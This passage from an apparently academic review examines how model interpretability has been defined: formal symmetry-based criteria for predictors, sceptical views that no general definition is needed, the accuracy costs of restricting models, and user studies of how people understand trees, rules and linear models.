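A definition closer to functional interpretability asks whether the user can predict the model's outputs. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, represent the user by a function h, which gives the answer the user would reach, and add a translation from the model's terms into the user's. A model m is interpretable for the user if, for every input x,

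translation of m(x) = h(translation of x).

In their example, a model receives two numbers that describe a picture of a digit and returns a third. The translation turns the inputs into "is it a one?" and "is it red?", and the output into "is it even?". For a picture with inputs (0, 0), the model returns 1, which translates as "even". The user can instead translate the inputs, learn that the digit is neither a one nor red, and conclude from this that it is even. The model is interpretable for this user if the two routes lead to the same answer for every picture.

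The definition allows for degrees of interpretability. An officer might believe that the bank's three-leaf tree gives applicants with two or more missed payments a score of 0.8 and everyone else 0.2. The officer is wrong only about applicants with fewer missed payments and an income under 30, who score 0.5. If these make up 15% of applicants, the officer predicts the score correctly for the other 85%, and Barbiero and colleagues would call the tree partially interpretable for this officer.

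However, the definition excludes nothing unless h is limited in some way. If h is the model itself, running on the user's laptop, and the translation changes nothing, the two routes always agree, even for a network with a billion parameters. Barbiero and colleagues accept that every function is interpretable in principle, and add that some users can't easily understand some interpretable functions. But then the distinction one wanted from the definition depends on the word "easily" instead.

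Checking the condition directly is also infeasible for most models. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, which is too many to check. (It is far fewer than the number of atoms in the observable universe, although Barbiero and colleagues say it is more.) Barbiero and colleagues propose to shorten the task with concepts, which are properties such as "red" or "round" that the user has words for. If the output depends only on three yes/no concepts, there are eight combinations to check instead of 2^100 images. This saves less work than it appears to, because someone still has to establish that the model detects "round" in the same images as the user does, which is again a question about all possible images.

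Correct predictions don't guarantee that a model's concepts match those of the person using it. A model might label every picture of a 0 as "one" and every picture of a 1 as "zero", and then classify only the pictures labelled "one" as even. Its answers about evenness would always be right, although its label "one" means 0 and its label "zero" means 1.

For reasons like these, the group soon gave up the idea that prediction is enough. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) call a user's ability to predict outputs essential but insufficient. They define interpretable models by four symmetries. A symmetry is something that stays the same under a change, as a circle does when it rotates. Under their definition, the user must be able to predict the model's outputs. The model must discard information irrelevant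 to the task, such as the brightness of a single pixel. Its concepts must mean what the user means by them. It must also belong to the user's hypothesis space, the set of functions the user can reason about.

The hypothesis space supplies the missing limit on h. To illustrate it, they use a model with two yes/no inputs that probably returns yes when exactly one of them is true. It calculates a score and then converts the score into a probability. With suitable settings, the score is −2 when the inputs are equal, a probability of 0.12, and 2 when they differ, a probability of 0.88. A student can reason only with weighted sums, which cannot produce these scores, for the same reason that no threshold rule computes the odd-number function. The model is therefore not interpretable for the student. A researcher who can also use bent lines can write the score as

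4x1 + 4x2 − 8 × (x1 + x2 − 1)+ − 2,

where the plus sign again means that negative values count as zero. For the researcher, the model is interpretable.

The student in this example is implausible. Anyone can remember "probably yes if exactly one is true" and predict all four cases without a formula. The student fails only because the theory represents people by the formulas they can use. To represent real students, the theory would have to include verbal rules, small tables and whatever else they reason with, and it isn't clear that these form a well-defined set of functions.

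### Three premises and a toy case

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) presents a general method that starts from premises about a particular user and turns each premise into a symmetry, then each symmetry into a constraint. Researchers can measure how far a trained model violates the constraint, penalise violations during training, or design a model that cannot violate it.

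Their worked-out theory has three premises. In the table, z and z′ are two inputs, such as photographs of fruit, and f is the model's output. The user and the model each give every photograph a score for a concept such as roundness.

| Premise | Formal condition |
|---|---|
| Model and user agree on the concepts | If the user's score is higher for z′ than for z, so is the model's |
| The concepts fix the output | If z′ and z have the same concept scores, f(z′) = f(z) |
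| The model combines concepts only in ways the user can handle | Every transformation T in a set that depends on the user leaves f unchanged: T(f) = f |

Turning a photograph of an apple upside down doesn't change the apple's roundness or size. If those are the only concepts, the second condition requires the model to give the same output for both orientations. Barbiero and colleagues state this condition for small changes around a given input, and it holds globally if it holds around every input.

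The condition on combinations is more abstract. Suppose the user can handle only linear functions. The transformation T then replaces the function's value at each point c with the average of its values at equal distances on either side, so T(f) = f means that

f(c) = ½ × [f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)]

for every distance δ. A straight line passes this test. For f(c) = c², the average is c² + δ², which is too large by δ², so the function fails. Other transformations pick out functions that ignore a particular concept, or functions that are constant within regions whose boundaries the user has fixed. The latter correspond to trees.

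A small case shows how the conditions work together, and also a gap between them. A user who can handle only linear functions gives three apples roundness scores of 1, 2 and 3. The model gives them 1, 4 and 9 and returns

f = 0.1 × (model's roundness score).

The model meets all three conditions. It ranks the apples in the same order as the user, its output depends only on roundness, and that output is a linear function of its roundness score. But its outputs for the three apples are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, so a user who has seen the first two and reasons linearly from their own scores will wrongly predict 0.7 for the third.

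The gap arises because the agreement condition concerns only the order of the scores, while linearity depends on their scale. The user could avoid the mistake by reading the model's scores instead of their own. One could also require the two scales to match, but Barbiero and colleagues reject this because it makes models perform worse when people's scores are noisy. The problem doesn't arise with yes/no concepts.

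They do have evidence that a network can match human scores more closely on average while reversing their order more often. In a small experiment with artificial data, they trained one network only to match human scores, trained another with an added penalty for reversing the human order, and designed a third to follow that order. The first had the smallest average error but the most reversals, and the third had the fewest reversals.

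Another of their experiments supports building the constraints into a model's design. They penalised a network when its output varied independently of the concepts, but applied the penalty around only one input. The network learned to satisfy the constraint near that input but not elsewhere, whereas a model whose output is by construction a function of the concepts satisfies it everywhere.

### Applying the conditions to large models

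Barbiero and colleagues also tested CLIP, Moondream2 and Qwen2, three existing large models that handle both images and text. They made copies of an image of a handwritten digit, each redder than the last, and checked whether the models ranked them correctly. The models' rankings often differed from one another and from the true order. For Moondream2 and Qwen2, the answer could change when the same two images swapped sides. These errors matter because researchers use such models to label concepts automatically. Moondream2's internal representation did, however, contain the information needed to rank the images. When Barbiero and colleagues used it to match each test image to the most similar one in an ordered set of reference images, the ranking was perfect.

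To test whether concepts determine the output, they measured how much of the output's response to small input changes lies outside the directions in which the concepts change. The measure runs from 0, when the concepts account for all of the response, to 1, when they account for none. They asked the language model Qwen2.5 to write out reasoning with its answers and treated the reasoning as the concepts. They found values consistently above 0.8 and conclude that such reasoning doesn't by itself make a model interpretable, since the answer seems largely independent of it.

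Steerling-8B, a language model that its developers organised around concepts, did much better. It has about 33,000 concepts learned from labels and about 101,000 formed without them. Barbiero and colleagues left the unlabelled concepts out of the calculation and added the labelled ones in order of activation. With about 500, the value fell below 0.1. Nobody can keep 500 concepts in mind, so they also tried keeping only the 16 most active. The model's predictions then depended on exactly those 16, but the predictions got worse.

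These values tend to fall as the number of concepts grows. If a model has as many independent concepts as inputs, the concepts cover every direction in which the input can change, and the value is 0 for any function. A low value is therefore informative only if there are far fewer concepts than inputs. It is also less informative about Steerling as people use it, because the unlabelled concepts are then switched on.

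### Accuracy and the residual

Many people believe that interpretable models have to be less accurate, and the theory explains when this is so. A model that satisfies all the conditions can use only what the concepts capture, and can combine it only in permitted ways. As a result,

information in the best permitted output ≤ information in the concepts ≤ information in the full input,

where "information" means information about the correct answer. A loss isn't inevitable. If the concepts capture everything relevant and the user can handle the best way of combining them, all three quantities are equal. For language, they are far from equal, because no manageable list of concepts determines the next word.

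Barbiero and colleagues argue that satisfying the conditions and making accurate predictions "need not be alternatives" even then. Their solution is to add a residual, a second component that sees the whole input and supplies what the concepts miss:

output = interpretable part + residual.

They place two requirements on it, isolation and consistency. Isolation means that the residual must not influence how the interpretable part learns, so switching the residual off leaves the same model that training without it would have produced. Consistency means that changing a concept must change the full output by the same amount as it changes the interpretable part's output.

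To compare designs, Barbiero and colleagues trained five small language models on a corpus based on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The models had a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the four concept-based ones used 623 automatically extracted concepts. The main measure of accuracy was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token under a model's predictions, so lower is better. They also measured how strongly changing a concept affects the next token.

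| Model | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | 4.21 | Reference | Not applicable |
| Concepts only | 4.92 | More than 10 times the reference | Strongest |
| Unrestricted residual | 9.78 | Within a small factor of the reference | About a third of "concepts only" |
| Design based on Steerling | 6.07 | Within a small factor of the reference | Weakest |
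| Isolated and consistent residual | 6.02 | Lowest of the four concept-based models | About twice "unrestricted residual" |

The new design does best among the models with a residual, predicting more accurately than the others and keeping about two thirds of the effect that concepts have in the concepts-only model. The effect is the same whether the residual is on or off, as consistency requires. Raising a group of concepts also more than doubled the probability of its associated words. Comparing effects with the Steerling design is less direct, because changing a concept in that design means inserting it into an earlier layer. The models with a residual were also larger than the ordinary model, which makes their accuracy slightly less impressive.

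The trade-off remains despite these results. When the residual is switched off, the new model's perplexity returns to that of the concepts-only model. The accurate model and the interpretable one are still different predictors, although they now share a component. Barbiero and colleagues count the new design as meeting the condition that concepts fix the output, but by their own definition only the interpretable part meets it.

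Suppose the bank adds to its linear score the output of a neural network that reads the applicant's whole record, including the postcode. Two applicants who both earn 40 and have missed one payment get 0.50 from the linear part. If the network adds 0.10 for one and subtracts 0.05 for the other, their scores are 0.60 and 0.45. An officer who knows only the linear part, even perfectly, can't predict either score.

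Consistency, as Barbiero and colleagues define it, lets the officer predict how the score responds when a concept changes but the input does not. In the bank's case, someone would overwrite the income inside the model, while the residual would still be computed from the old record. If income rises from 40 to 50 in this way, the linear part falls by 0.05, and so does the full score. But a real applicant who earns 50 has a different record. The residual might then be 0.18 instead of 0.10, and the full score would be 0.63, higher than before. Consistency therefore guarantees control over the model, which is useful to someone who wants to steer a language model towards certain words, but it doesn't guarantee correct what-if inferences about other inputs, which understanding the predictor as a whole requires.

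The design is still an improvement on an opaque model. A user can see how much of a score comes from the part they understand, and if the residual is usually tiny, they understand the predictor approximately. The larger the residual, the less of the predictor they understand, and for language the difference in perplexity suggests that the residual is large.

### What the user can handle

In the bank's case, the two-input linear score, the three-leaf tree, a tree with fifty thousand leaves and a neural network all satisfy the first two premises. The officer already shares the concepts of income and missed payments, and every function of these two inputs depends only on them. Whether any of these models is interpretable therefore depends entirely on whether it combines the two inputs in ways the officer can handle.

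The theory takes the answer to that question as given. Barbiero and colleagues wrote in their paper on symmetries that properties such as linearity, sparsity or monotonicity characterise a user's hypothesis space, and that these "are assumed to be given". *The Standard Interpretable Model* replaces the list of properties with a set of transformations, but someone has to specify that set too.

Stating the premise as a symmetry doesn't narrow the choice, because Barbiero and colleagues point out that transformations can characterise any family of functions. For example, someone who wants to count all neural networks with a billion parameters as easy to handle can choose a transformation that adds 1 to every function except those such a network can compute. Only the networks' functions then stay the same. One can object that no user could handle this transformation, but the theory contains no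 test that would exclude it.

The more natural sets have a different problem: they don't limit a model's size. A linear model with five hundred weights passes the averaging test perfectly, while a slightly bent curve with one input fails it. In the experiment with children's stories, the map from concepts to tokens counts as suitable for the user because it is linear, although each of the 2,000 tokens can have a different weight for each of 623 concepts. A limit on the number of weights would solve this, but somebody would have to choose the limit and then decide how many leaves are as hard to follow as that many weights. The attempts to measure simplicity on one scale failed over these same questions.

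Barbiero and colleagues consider a similar objection in their paper on symmetries, that their framework may not capture properties without an agreed formal definition, and they mention that there are many views of what "simple" is. They reply that the framework can grow, because researchers can examine each new property and find that it follows from the existing symmetries or calls for another. They also reject Murphy's 2023 claim that a universal mathematical definition of interpretability will never exist, on the ground that their symmetries are universal and still refer to a user. They are right that a definition can do both, since "the user can handle this function" has the same form for everyone. But "this function is simple" also has the same form for everyone, so a universal form doesn't solve the original problem of saying which functions are simple.

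*The Standard Interpretable Model* offers a better reply. The premises depend on the user, and different premises yield different theories, each internally consistent. Barbiero and colleagues compare this to geometry, where changing Euclid's postulates gives another valid geometry. Once the premises are fixed, a model's interpretability is objective and can be determined without experiments with people.

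The comparison with geometry is a good one, but it also shows that evidence about users is missing. Each geometry is consistent, so people have to measure physical space to determine which one describes it. Similarly, even if a proof shows that a model suits users who can reason only about linear relationships, it takes an experiment to show that loan officers are such users. Barbiero and colleagues accept that user studies could refute claims about what people can predict, and they leave the choice of premises to such studies. But their own experiments had no human participants, and they chose the premise of linearity themselves. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, the conditions Barbiero and colleagues propose are proxies that still need validation.

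The theory therefore answers a slightly different question. It gives a formal criterion for whether a predictor suits a user with a given description, which is valuable to engineers who know their users. It also explains how the same tree can be clear to one person and opaque to another without either being wrong. It doesn't explain why people find a ten-leaf tree and a ten-weight linear model easy, since it would work equally well with any other list of easy functions. Rudin's view that constraints should come from the subject area has the same structure, except that the domain, rather than the user, supplies what the formal theory cannot.

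Naming the user also raises a practical problem when there are several users. A predictor that has to be interpretable for everyone must lie in every user's hypothesis space. For the student and the researcher, that leaves only weighted sums. Suppose that one officer can understand only linear functions and another only functions that are constant within regions, as small trees are. Räz showed that, for continuous inputs, only constant functions belong to both families, so a bank that wanted one predictor for both officers would have to give every applicant the same score. Few real officers are so limited, but the bank would have to test them to find out which functions they can understand.

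## The view that no general definition is needed

A bank usually wants an interpretable model so that it can catch discrimination, avoid costly mistakes and answer applicants who complain. Some researchers conclude that the bank can pursue these aims without a general definition of interpretability, and that searching for one may distract from them.

### Several ideas under one word

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, noticed that researchers often called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He reviewed the literature to see whether they shared an unwritten definition, and concluded that the term was ill-defined.

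Lipton's argument starts with why people ask for interpretability. Measuring accuracy takes only a model's predictions and the correct answers, so anyone who asks for an interpretation as well must want something that accuracy doesn't measure. He found five such aims in the literature. People want to trust a model, to form hypotheses about causes, to know whether the model will work in new conditions, to get useful information for their own decisions, and to make sure that decisions are fair.

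These aims can conflict. The credit-scoring company FICO trains linear models, which it chose partly because they are interpretable. An applicant who understands such a score can improve it by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which lowers the ratio of debt to available credit. Making the score clearer to applicants can therefore make it less useful to the lender.

Lipton also distinguishes three senses of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For example, one can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, but deep networks have no such guarantee.

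A model can be transparent in one sense and not in another. A linear model with five hundred inputs needs five hundred multiplications for each prediction. A small neural network with two inputs, three units in the middle and one output needs only nine, so it is easier to simulate, even though its training is harder to analyse. Lipton adds that linear models often need heavily processed inputs to match the accuracy of deep networks, and these inputs may mean nothing to a reader. Whether linear models are more interpretable than neural networks therefore depends on which sense of "interpretable" one chooses.

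Simulatability covers both the size of the model and the work needed for one prediction. A balanced tree with fifty thousand leaves needs at most sixteen questions to score an applicant, but nobody could take in the whole tree. Even a single path can mislead a reader. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) reports that tree paths can contain any number of redundant tests. If the bank's small tree tests income first, the path for an applicant with two missed payments includes a question about income, although every applicant with two missed payments scores 0.8 whatever their income.

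This is a strong case against using the word "interpretability" without explanation, but a weaker one against defining anything. In the 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton asks researchers to fix a specific definition whenever they make a claim about interpretability, and says that they can show directly whether a model has a given form of transparency. Functional interpretability is a narrower notion of this kind. It excludes algorithmic transparency because it concerns a trained predictor, not how training produced it.

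Räz uses the same restriction to answer another of Lipton's points. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Räz accepts that this is a real problem, but says it concerns the relation between the model and the world. Someone can know exactly how a given predictor responds to vaccination even if a different choice of inputs would reverse the sign of the weight.

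### Pursuing the aims directly

The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability* (2020). According to Beisbart and Räz's *Philosophy of science at sea* (2022), she argues that interpretability can help people justify their use of a model, deal with bias, and combine human judgement with the model's output. But she thinks each goal can be described without mentioning interpretability, so people should pursue the goals themselves. Pederferri's summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report* (2022) adds that Krishnan finds the concept unclear and hard to implement technically, and wants to leave room for a variety of tools.

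The bank could pursue each of its aims without anyone understanding the predictor as a whole. To look for discrimination, it can estimate how often it refuses applicants who would have repaid, and compare the rates for men and women. It can also switch the gender on each application and see whether the score changes. To justify relying on the model, the bank can test it on new borrowers. To help a refused applicant, it can search for a change that would reverse the decision, such as a higher income.

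Others have made similar arguments. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) describes a growing recognition that transparency and interpretability do too little to support goals like fairness and the ability to challenge a decision. It points to methods that serve people's needs more directly, such as telling them what would have changed the outcome or letting them correct faulty data. Grote holds that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond its training data or to help clinicians make good decisions with it.

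Beisbart and Räz find Krishnan's conclusion "too quick" for two reasons. Interpretability may have value in itself, and it may be useful for many purposes, like money. The first reason is weak for a bank's risk score, since hardly anyone would want to understand one out of curiosity. The second is stronger, because a bank might want to understand its predictor before it knows what will go wrong, just as people save money without knowing what they will need it for.

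A medical example from Lipton supports this. A model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk, because such patients had received more aggressive treatment in the past. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma might lose the treatment that had lowered their risk. Testing the model on more patients from the same records wouldn't reveal the danger, because they would show the same pattern. A test aimed at asthma would reveal it, but someone would first have to think of that test. A doctor who read the model's formula could notice the problem without having suspected it.

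Krishnan's supporters could reply that the hospital should vary every input for every patient and look for surprising effects. This might well work, but it is a systematic way of finding out what the function does, so the hospital would still be pursuing functional interpretability.

Another difficulty is that some aims are hard to state precisely. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need interpretability when they can't fully specify what they want from a system, and suggest that fairness may be too abstract to encode completely. Lipton also says that interpretations serve objectives we "struggle to model formally". If he is right, his account counts against the advice to pursue each aim directly, at least where that means optimising or testing for it. A panel could still judge whether individual decisions were fair without a formula for fairness, but only in the cases it reviewed.

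### Interpretation as something done to an explanation

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, reply that the existence of other solutions is no reason to give up on defining interpretability. But they define interpretation as something one does to an explanation to make it more understandable, rather than as a property of the model.

Erasmus and colleagues base their argument on the distinction between explanation and understanding. They discuss a neural network with 18 layers that classifies the density of breast tissue in mammograms. One can explain a classification by listing the numbers that represent the image, all the network's weights, and the rule that the image goes into the most probable class, and then deducing the result. This is a valid explanation by a standard account in the philosophy of science, even though no radiologist could follow it. Adding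 more layers would make the deduction longer but no less valid. They therefore say that complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but does not stop it from being an explanation.

Interpreting this explanation means producing a second one that people find easier to understand. The second may cover fewer cases. For example, a network that has learned to return the absolute value of a number gives 3 for both −3 and 3. A simpler explanation, which covers only positive inputs, is that the network returns the input unchanged. An interpretation may also approximate the original, or express the same content in another form, as when someone redraws the bank's four-leaf tree with three leaves.

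On this account, a predictor can become more interpretable without changing if someone finds a better way to explain it. That seems right, since an ensemble of five hundred one-split trees is hard to read until someone shows that it equals the sum of ten curves.

Beisbart and Räz call the distinction between explainability and interpretability "rather stipulative". They object that researchers who want to interpret a model usually start with the model and its behaviour, not with an explanation they want to improve. The phrase "more understandable" is a more serious problem for a formal criterion, because Erasmus and colleagues accept that understanding depends partly on the person and give no measure of it. Their account clarifies what interpretation is, but someone still has to say which of two explanations is easier to understand.

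### What a restriction costs

In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) prove results about interpretable models without defining interpretability. They assume only that somebody has divided the available models into interpretable ones and the rest. They ask how accuracy changes if a learning algorithm that chooses the model with the fewest errors on the training data may choose only from the interpretable ones.

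A model's expected error on new cases has two parts:

error = approximation error + estimation error.

The approximation error is the error of the best model in the set the algorithm chooses from. The estimation error is the extra error that arises when the algorithm, with limited data, doesn't pick that model. Restricting the algorithm to a subset can reduce the estimation error, because a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit noise in the data, but it can't reduce the approximation error, since every model in the subset was already available.

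Suppose a bank lends in ten districts of equal size and uses only a borrower's district to predict whether they will repay. In nine districts 80% of borrowers repay, and in the tenth 40% do. There are 2^10, or 1,024, rules that make one prediction for each district. Suppose the bank counts only two of them as interpretable, "everyone repays" and "nobody repays".

The best of the 1,024 rules predicts repayment everywhere except in the tenth district. It is wrong for 20% of borrowers in nine districts and 40% in the tenth, which averages to 22%. The better of the two simple rules predicts that everyone repays and is wrong for 24%. With unlimited data, restricting the choice to the simple rules therefore raises the error rate by two percentage points.

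Suppose the bank has only one past borrower from each district. An algorithm that can choose any rule will copy these ten outcomes. In a district where 80% repay, it predicts repayment with probability 0.8 and default with probability 0.2, so its expected error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. In the tenth district the expected error is 0.48, and the average over all ten is about 0.34. The restricted algorithm goes by the majority of the ten outcomes and tosses a coin if they are tied. It picks the worse rule only about 4% of the time, so its expected error is about 0.26.

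| | All 1,024 rules | Two simple rules |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Estimation error with ten records | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Total error with ten records | 0.34 | 0.26 |

The same restriction lowers accuracy when data are plentiful and raises it when they are scarce. Dziugaite and colleagues use this to explain why some researchers report a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability while others find none. The restriction can also leave accuracy almost unchanged because the subset happens to contain a very good model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that, on tabular data, a single decision tree about five questions deep can often perform about as well as boosted trees, and gives an example with credit data from FICO.

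Requiring a readable rule can also make a feasible learning task infeasible, even when the readable rule would be just as accurate. For example, a rule might approve applicants who meet both conditions in at least one of three pairs: a job and a clean record, a home and savings, or a guarantor and a deposit. The same rule can be written as a list of eight triples, each with one condition from each pair, where applicants must meet at least one condition in every triple. The two versions always agree, but the first is much easier to read. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that finding a good rule of the first form is computationally infeasible in general, under a standard assumption, whereas a program can find a good list of triples efficiently.

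These results are useful because they hold for any choice of interpretable subset, but for the same reason they can't be used to judge whether the choice was a good one. They would apply equally to a subset that contained only trees with a prime number of leaves. Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions come from restricting a choice and not from any particular notion of interpretability. They also treat interpretability as a yes/no property on which everyone agrees, so their model can't rank two predictors within the subset by interpretability.

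### Judging research by what people do with it

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of research in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They propose to judge work on interpretability by the decisions it makes possible. They call such work actionable if its findings lead people to take actions they would not otherwise have taken, towards some other goal such as better performance or safety.

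They assess this on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a vague remark that it "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is the amount of evidence that the action helps. In one of their examples, researchers estimated how much each training demonstration helped or harmed a robot's performance. The researchers then removed harmful demonstrations and achieved state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data.

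Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives, not only with each other. This is a demanding test, because in a benchmark they cite, prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did.

The proposal gives researchers a reason to care about results without first settling what interpretability is. But it is a standard for evaluating research, whereas a formal criterion would apply to predictors. The robotics researchers improved their robot without necessarily understanding its predictor as a whole. Orgad and colleagues also still rely on the notion of understanding, since they list understandability among the criteria for explanations that guide users' decisions. They don't demand that all research be actionable, and they accept that exploratory work may prove useful later.

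### Choosing between two models

Räz's reply to the sceptics, that variety is not vagueness, answers the charge that the word means nothing. But it doesn't help an engineer decide which of two equally accurate models, a ten-leaf tree or a ten-weight linear model, loan officers will understand better. Regulators have a similar problem. Orgad and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act contains explainability requirements for high-risk systems, so someone has to decide which systems meet them.

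The sceptics can answer that people should compare models by how well they serve a particular purpose. In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Buchholz (2022) applies this idea to methods that explain models. He asks what someone wants explained, to whom and why, and holds that one should adopt a method if and only if it serves that purpose. The engineer could compare the two models by giving officers typical complaints and counting how many they resolve correctly with each. The regulator could limit the difference in error rates between men and women, and require banks to tell refused applicants what would have changed the decision.

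Defenders of this view can also argue that a general ranking may not exist. In the computational results, linear rules rank ahead of trees on some questions and behind them on others. If the order of two models depends on the question, no definition can give a single correct order, and adopting an official one would only hide the fact that the rankings differ.

A bank, however, has to choose its model before it knows all the questions its officers will face. A court may ask about a group of applicants that nobody had considered, or a recession may produce combinations of income and missed payments that were rare before. The bank therefore has reason to prefer the model about which its officers can answer the widest range of questions. Even if nobody can list that range, the bank could test its officers on a varied sample of questions about two models and treat the results as a rough guide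 to how well they understand each one, as teachers do with exams.

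## Whether simpler models are better understood by people

Researchers have run many experiments like the one a bank runs when it questions its officers about two models, and Doshi-Velez and Kim urged such work in 2017. The experiments test the first position, that simpler predictors are more interpretable, by checking whether people do better with a model that has fewer leaves, rules or weights. The main ones date from 2011 to 2022. Their age matters less than it usually does in machine learning because they study people reading small models, and neither the people nor the models have changed much.

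Researchers record how often people answer correctly, how long they take, and how easy they say the model is. These three outcomes often disagree.

### Leaves and paths

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, asked researchers, university staff and students in Slovenia and Croatia 98 questions. Of the 69 respondents, 52 answered all the questions and 17 answered only the first set of 30. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals, birds and insects. Four of the tasks had right and wrong answers.

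| Task | What respondents had to work out | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Which class the tree gives to a particular animal | 97.6% |
| Explain | Which features would have to change to put the animal in another class | 87.7% |
| Validate | Whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class, such as amphibians | 96.0% |
| Discover | Which property is unusual for a class, such as flightlessness in birds | 72.8% |

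Respondents also rated 11 whole trees on a five-point scale from very easy to very difficult. The average rating rose with the number of leaves, and the correlation was 0.97 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). The correlation with tree depth was only 0.57. Piltaver and colleagues also tried adding up the number of questions on the way to each leaf, which gives 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 for the bank's three-leaf tree. This total had a correlation of 0.74 with the ratings.

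This is the strongest support for a size count in any of these experiments, but it comes from opinions about 11 small trees, none of which respondents found difficult on average. When respondents had to use the trees, extra leaves slowed them down on nontrivial questions but had little effect on whether they answered correctly.

Performance depended most on how far down the tree a respondent had to read to answer the question. In the classification task, Piltaver and colleagues made 18 comparisons between questions that differed only in this depth. The deeper question took significantly longer in 13 of them, and respondents rated it significantly harder in 16. Because the work of answering a question depends on only one path through the tree, a tree with many leaves is as quick to use as one with few for an animal whose leaf is near the top.

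The way a tree was presented mattered about as much as its size. Respondents compared two versions at a time on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 means that the second is much easier to understand. On average, they favored a tree with 4 leaves over one with 10 by 1.9, a diagram over a plain-text version of the same tree by 2.3, and meaningful labels over meaningless ones by 1.5. A measure based only on the function a tree computes can't capture the last two differences, because both versions compute the same function.

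### What slows people down in a set of rules

A set of if-then rules can become more complicated in several ways. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied three of these: the number and length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often the same condition appeared. A newly defined concept works like an abbreviation. For example, one line might define "rested" as "calm or asleep", and later rules would use "rested".

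Lage and colleagues hand-wrote rules about which foods or medicines suit various aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants saw the rules and some facts about an alien, then had to predict a suitable recommendation, check a given one, or say whether changing one fact would change whether the recommendation was right. New concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did, in both settings and all three tasks.

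An earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), estimates that each new concept added about 8.4 seconds to the response time in one setting and 4.6 in the other. Each repetition added 2.4 and 2.1 seconds, respectively. Extra lines produced the largest increases. Harder rules slowed people down more than they reduced accuracy, so a researcher who measured only accuracy might have concluded that complexity hardly matters.

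In Lage and colleagues' 2018 study, people answered faster when concepts were written out wherever they were needed than when they were given names, by about 15 seconds in one setting and 12 in the other. They were also more satisfied with the written-out rules. The researchers had expected names to save time. Harman's argument about the symbol $ implies this result, since readers have to unpack an unfamiliar abbreviation. A measure of description length would still rate the abbreviated rules as simpler.

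Familiar concepts may make a model easier to follow. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Schmid and others in which people sometimes simulated programs more quickly when the programs used intermediate concepts they recognised. A loan officer who uses the debt-to-income ratio every day would presumably rather see its name than its definition.

Response times might also show how to weigh one kind of complexity against another, which the formal measures left open, but the weights differed between the two settings. In one, a new concept added 8.4 seconds and a repetition 2.4, so a concept counted for about three and a half repetitions. In the other, where the rules had exactly the same logical structure, it counted for only about two. Some of that gap may be noise. Still, the order of the two kinds of complexity was more consistent than the ratio between them, and combining them into a single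 score requires the ratio.

### Simulating a linear model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), the largest of these studies, reports four experiments on linear models, with 3,800 online participants in total and hypotheses registered in advance. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area and number of bathrooms. One group had no model. The others had a linear model that used either two of the facts or all eight, and they saw either its weights or only its predictions.

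Participants practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve new ones, they guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate of the price. Ten of these twelve were ordinary apartments, for which the two models' predictions matched when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Any difference between the groups on those ten therefore came from how Poursabzi and colleagues presented the model.

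People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, as Poursabzi and colleagues had expected. The result held in a second experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high. But people who saw all eight weights guessed worst, even compared with those who saw no weights and had only the practice examples. Poursabzi and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, but they found the same pattern in both experiments. An eight-weight formula is small for machine learning, and it would probably be simulatable by Lipton's definition, since anyone could work through it with a calculator. But it seems to have distracted people who were working quickly on a screen.

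Within one family, then, people tend to perform better with smaller trees, rule sets and linear models whose weights they can see, but size predicts performance only roughly. Lage and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson, in which 50 students compared pairs of trees and rule sets, as evidence that larger models can sometimes be more interpretable. Piltaver and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that complexity and understandability are negatively correlated. Both can be right if the correlation is only a tendency, as the other results also suggest.

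### Noticing the model's mistakes

Being able to simulate a model may not help people catch its errors. Poursabzi and colleagues tested this with an apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's prediction was far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms. In both of the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't.

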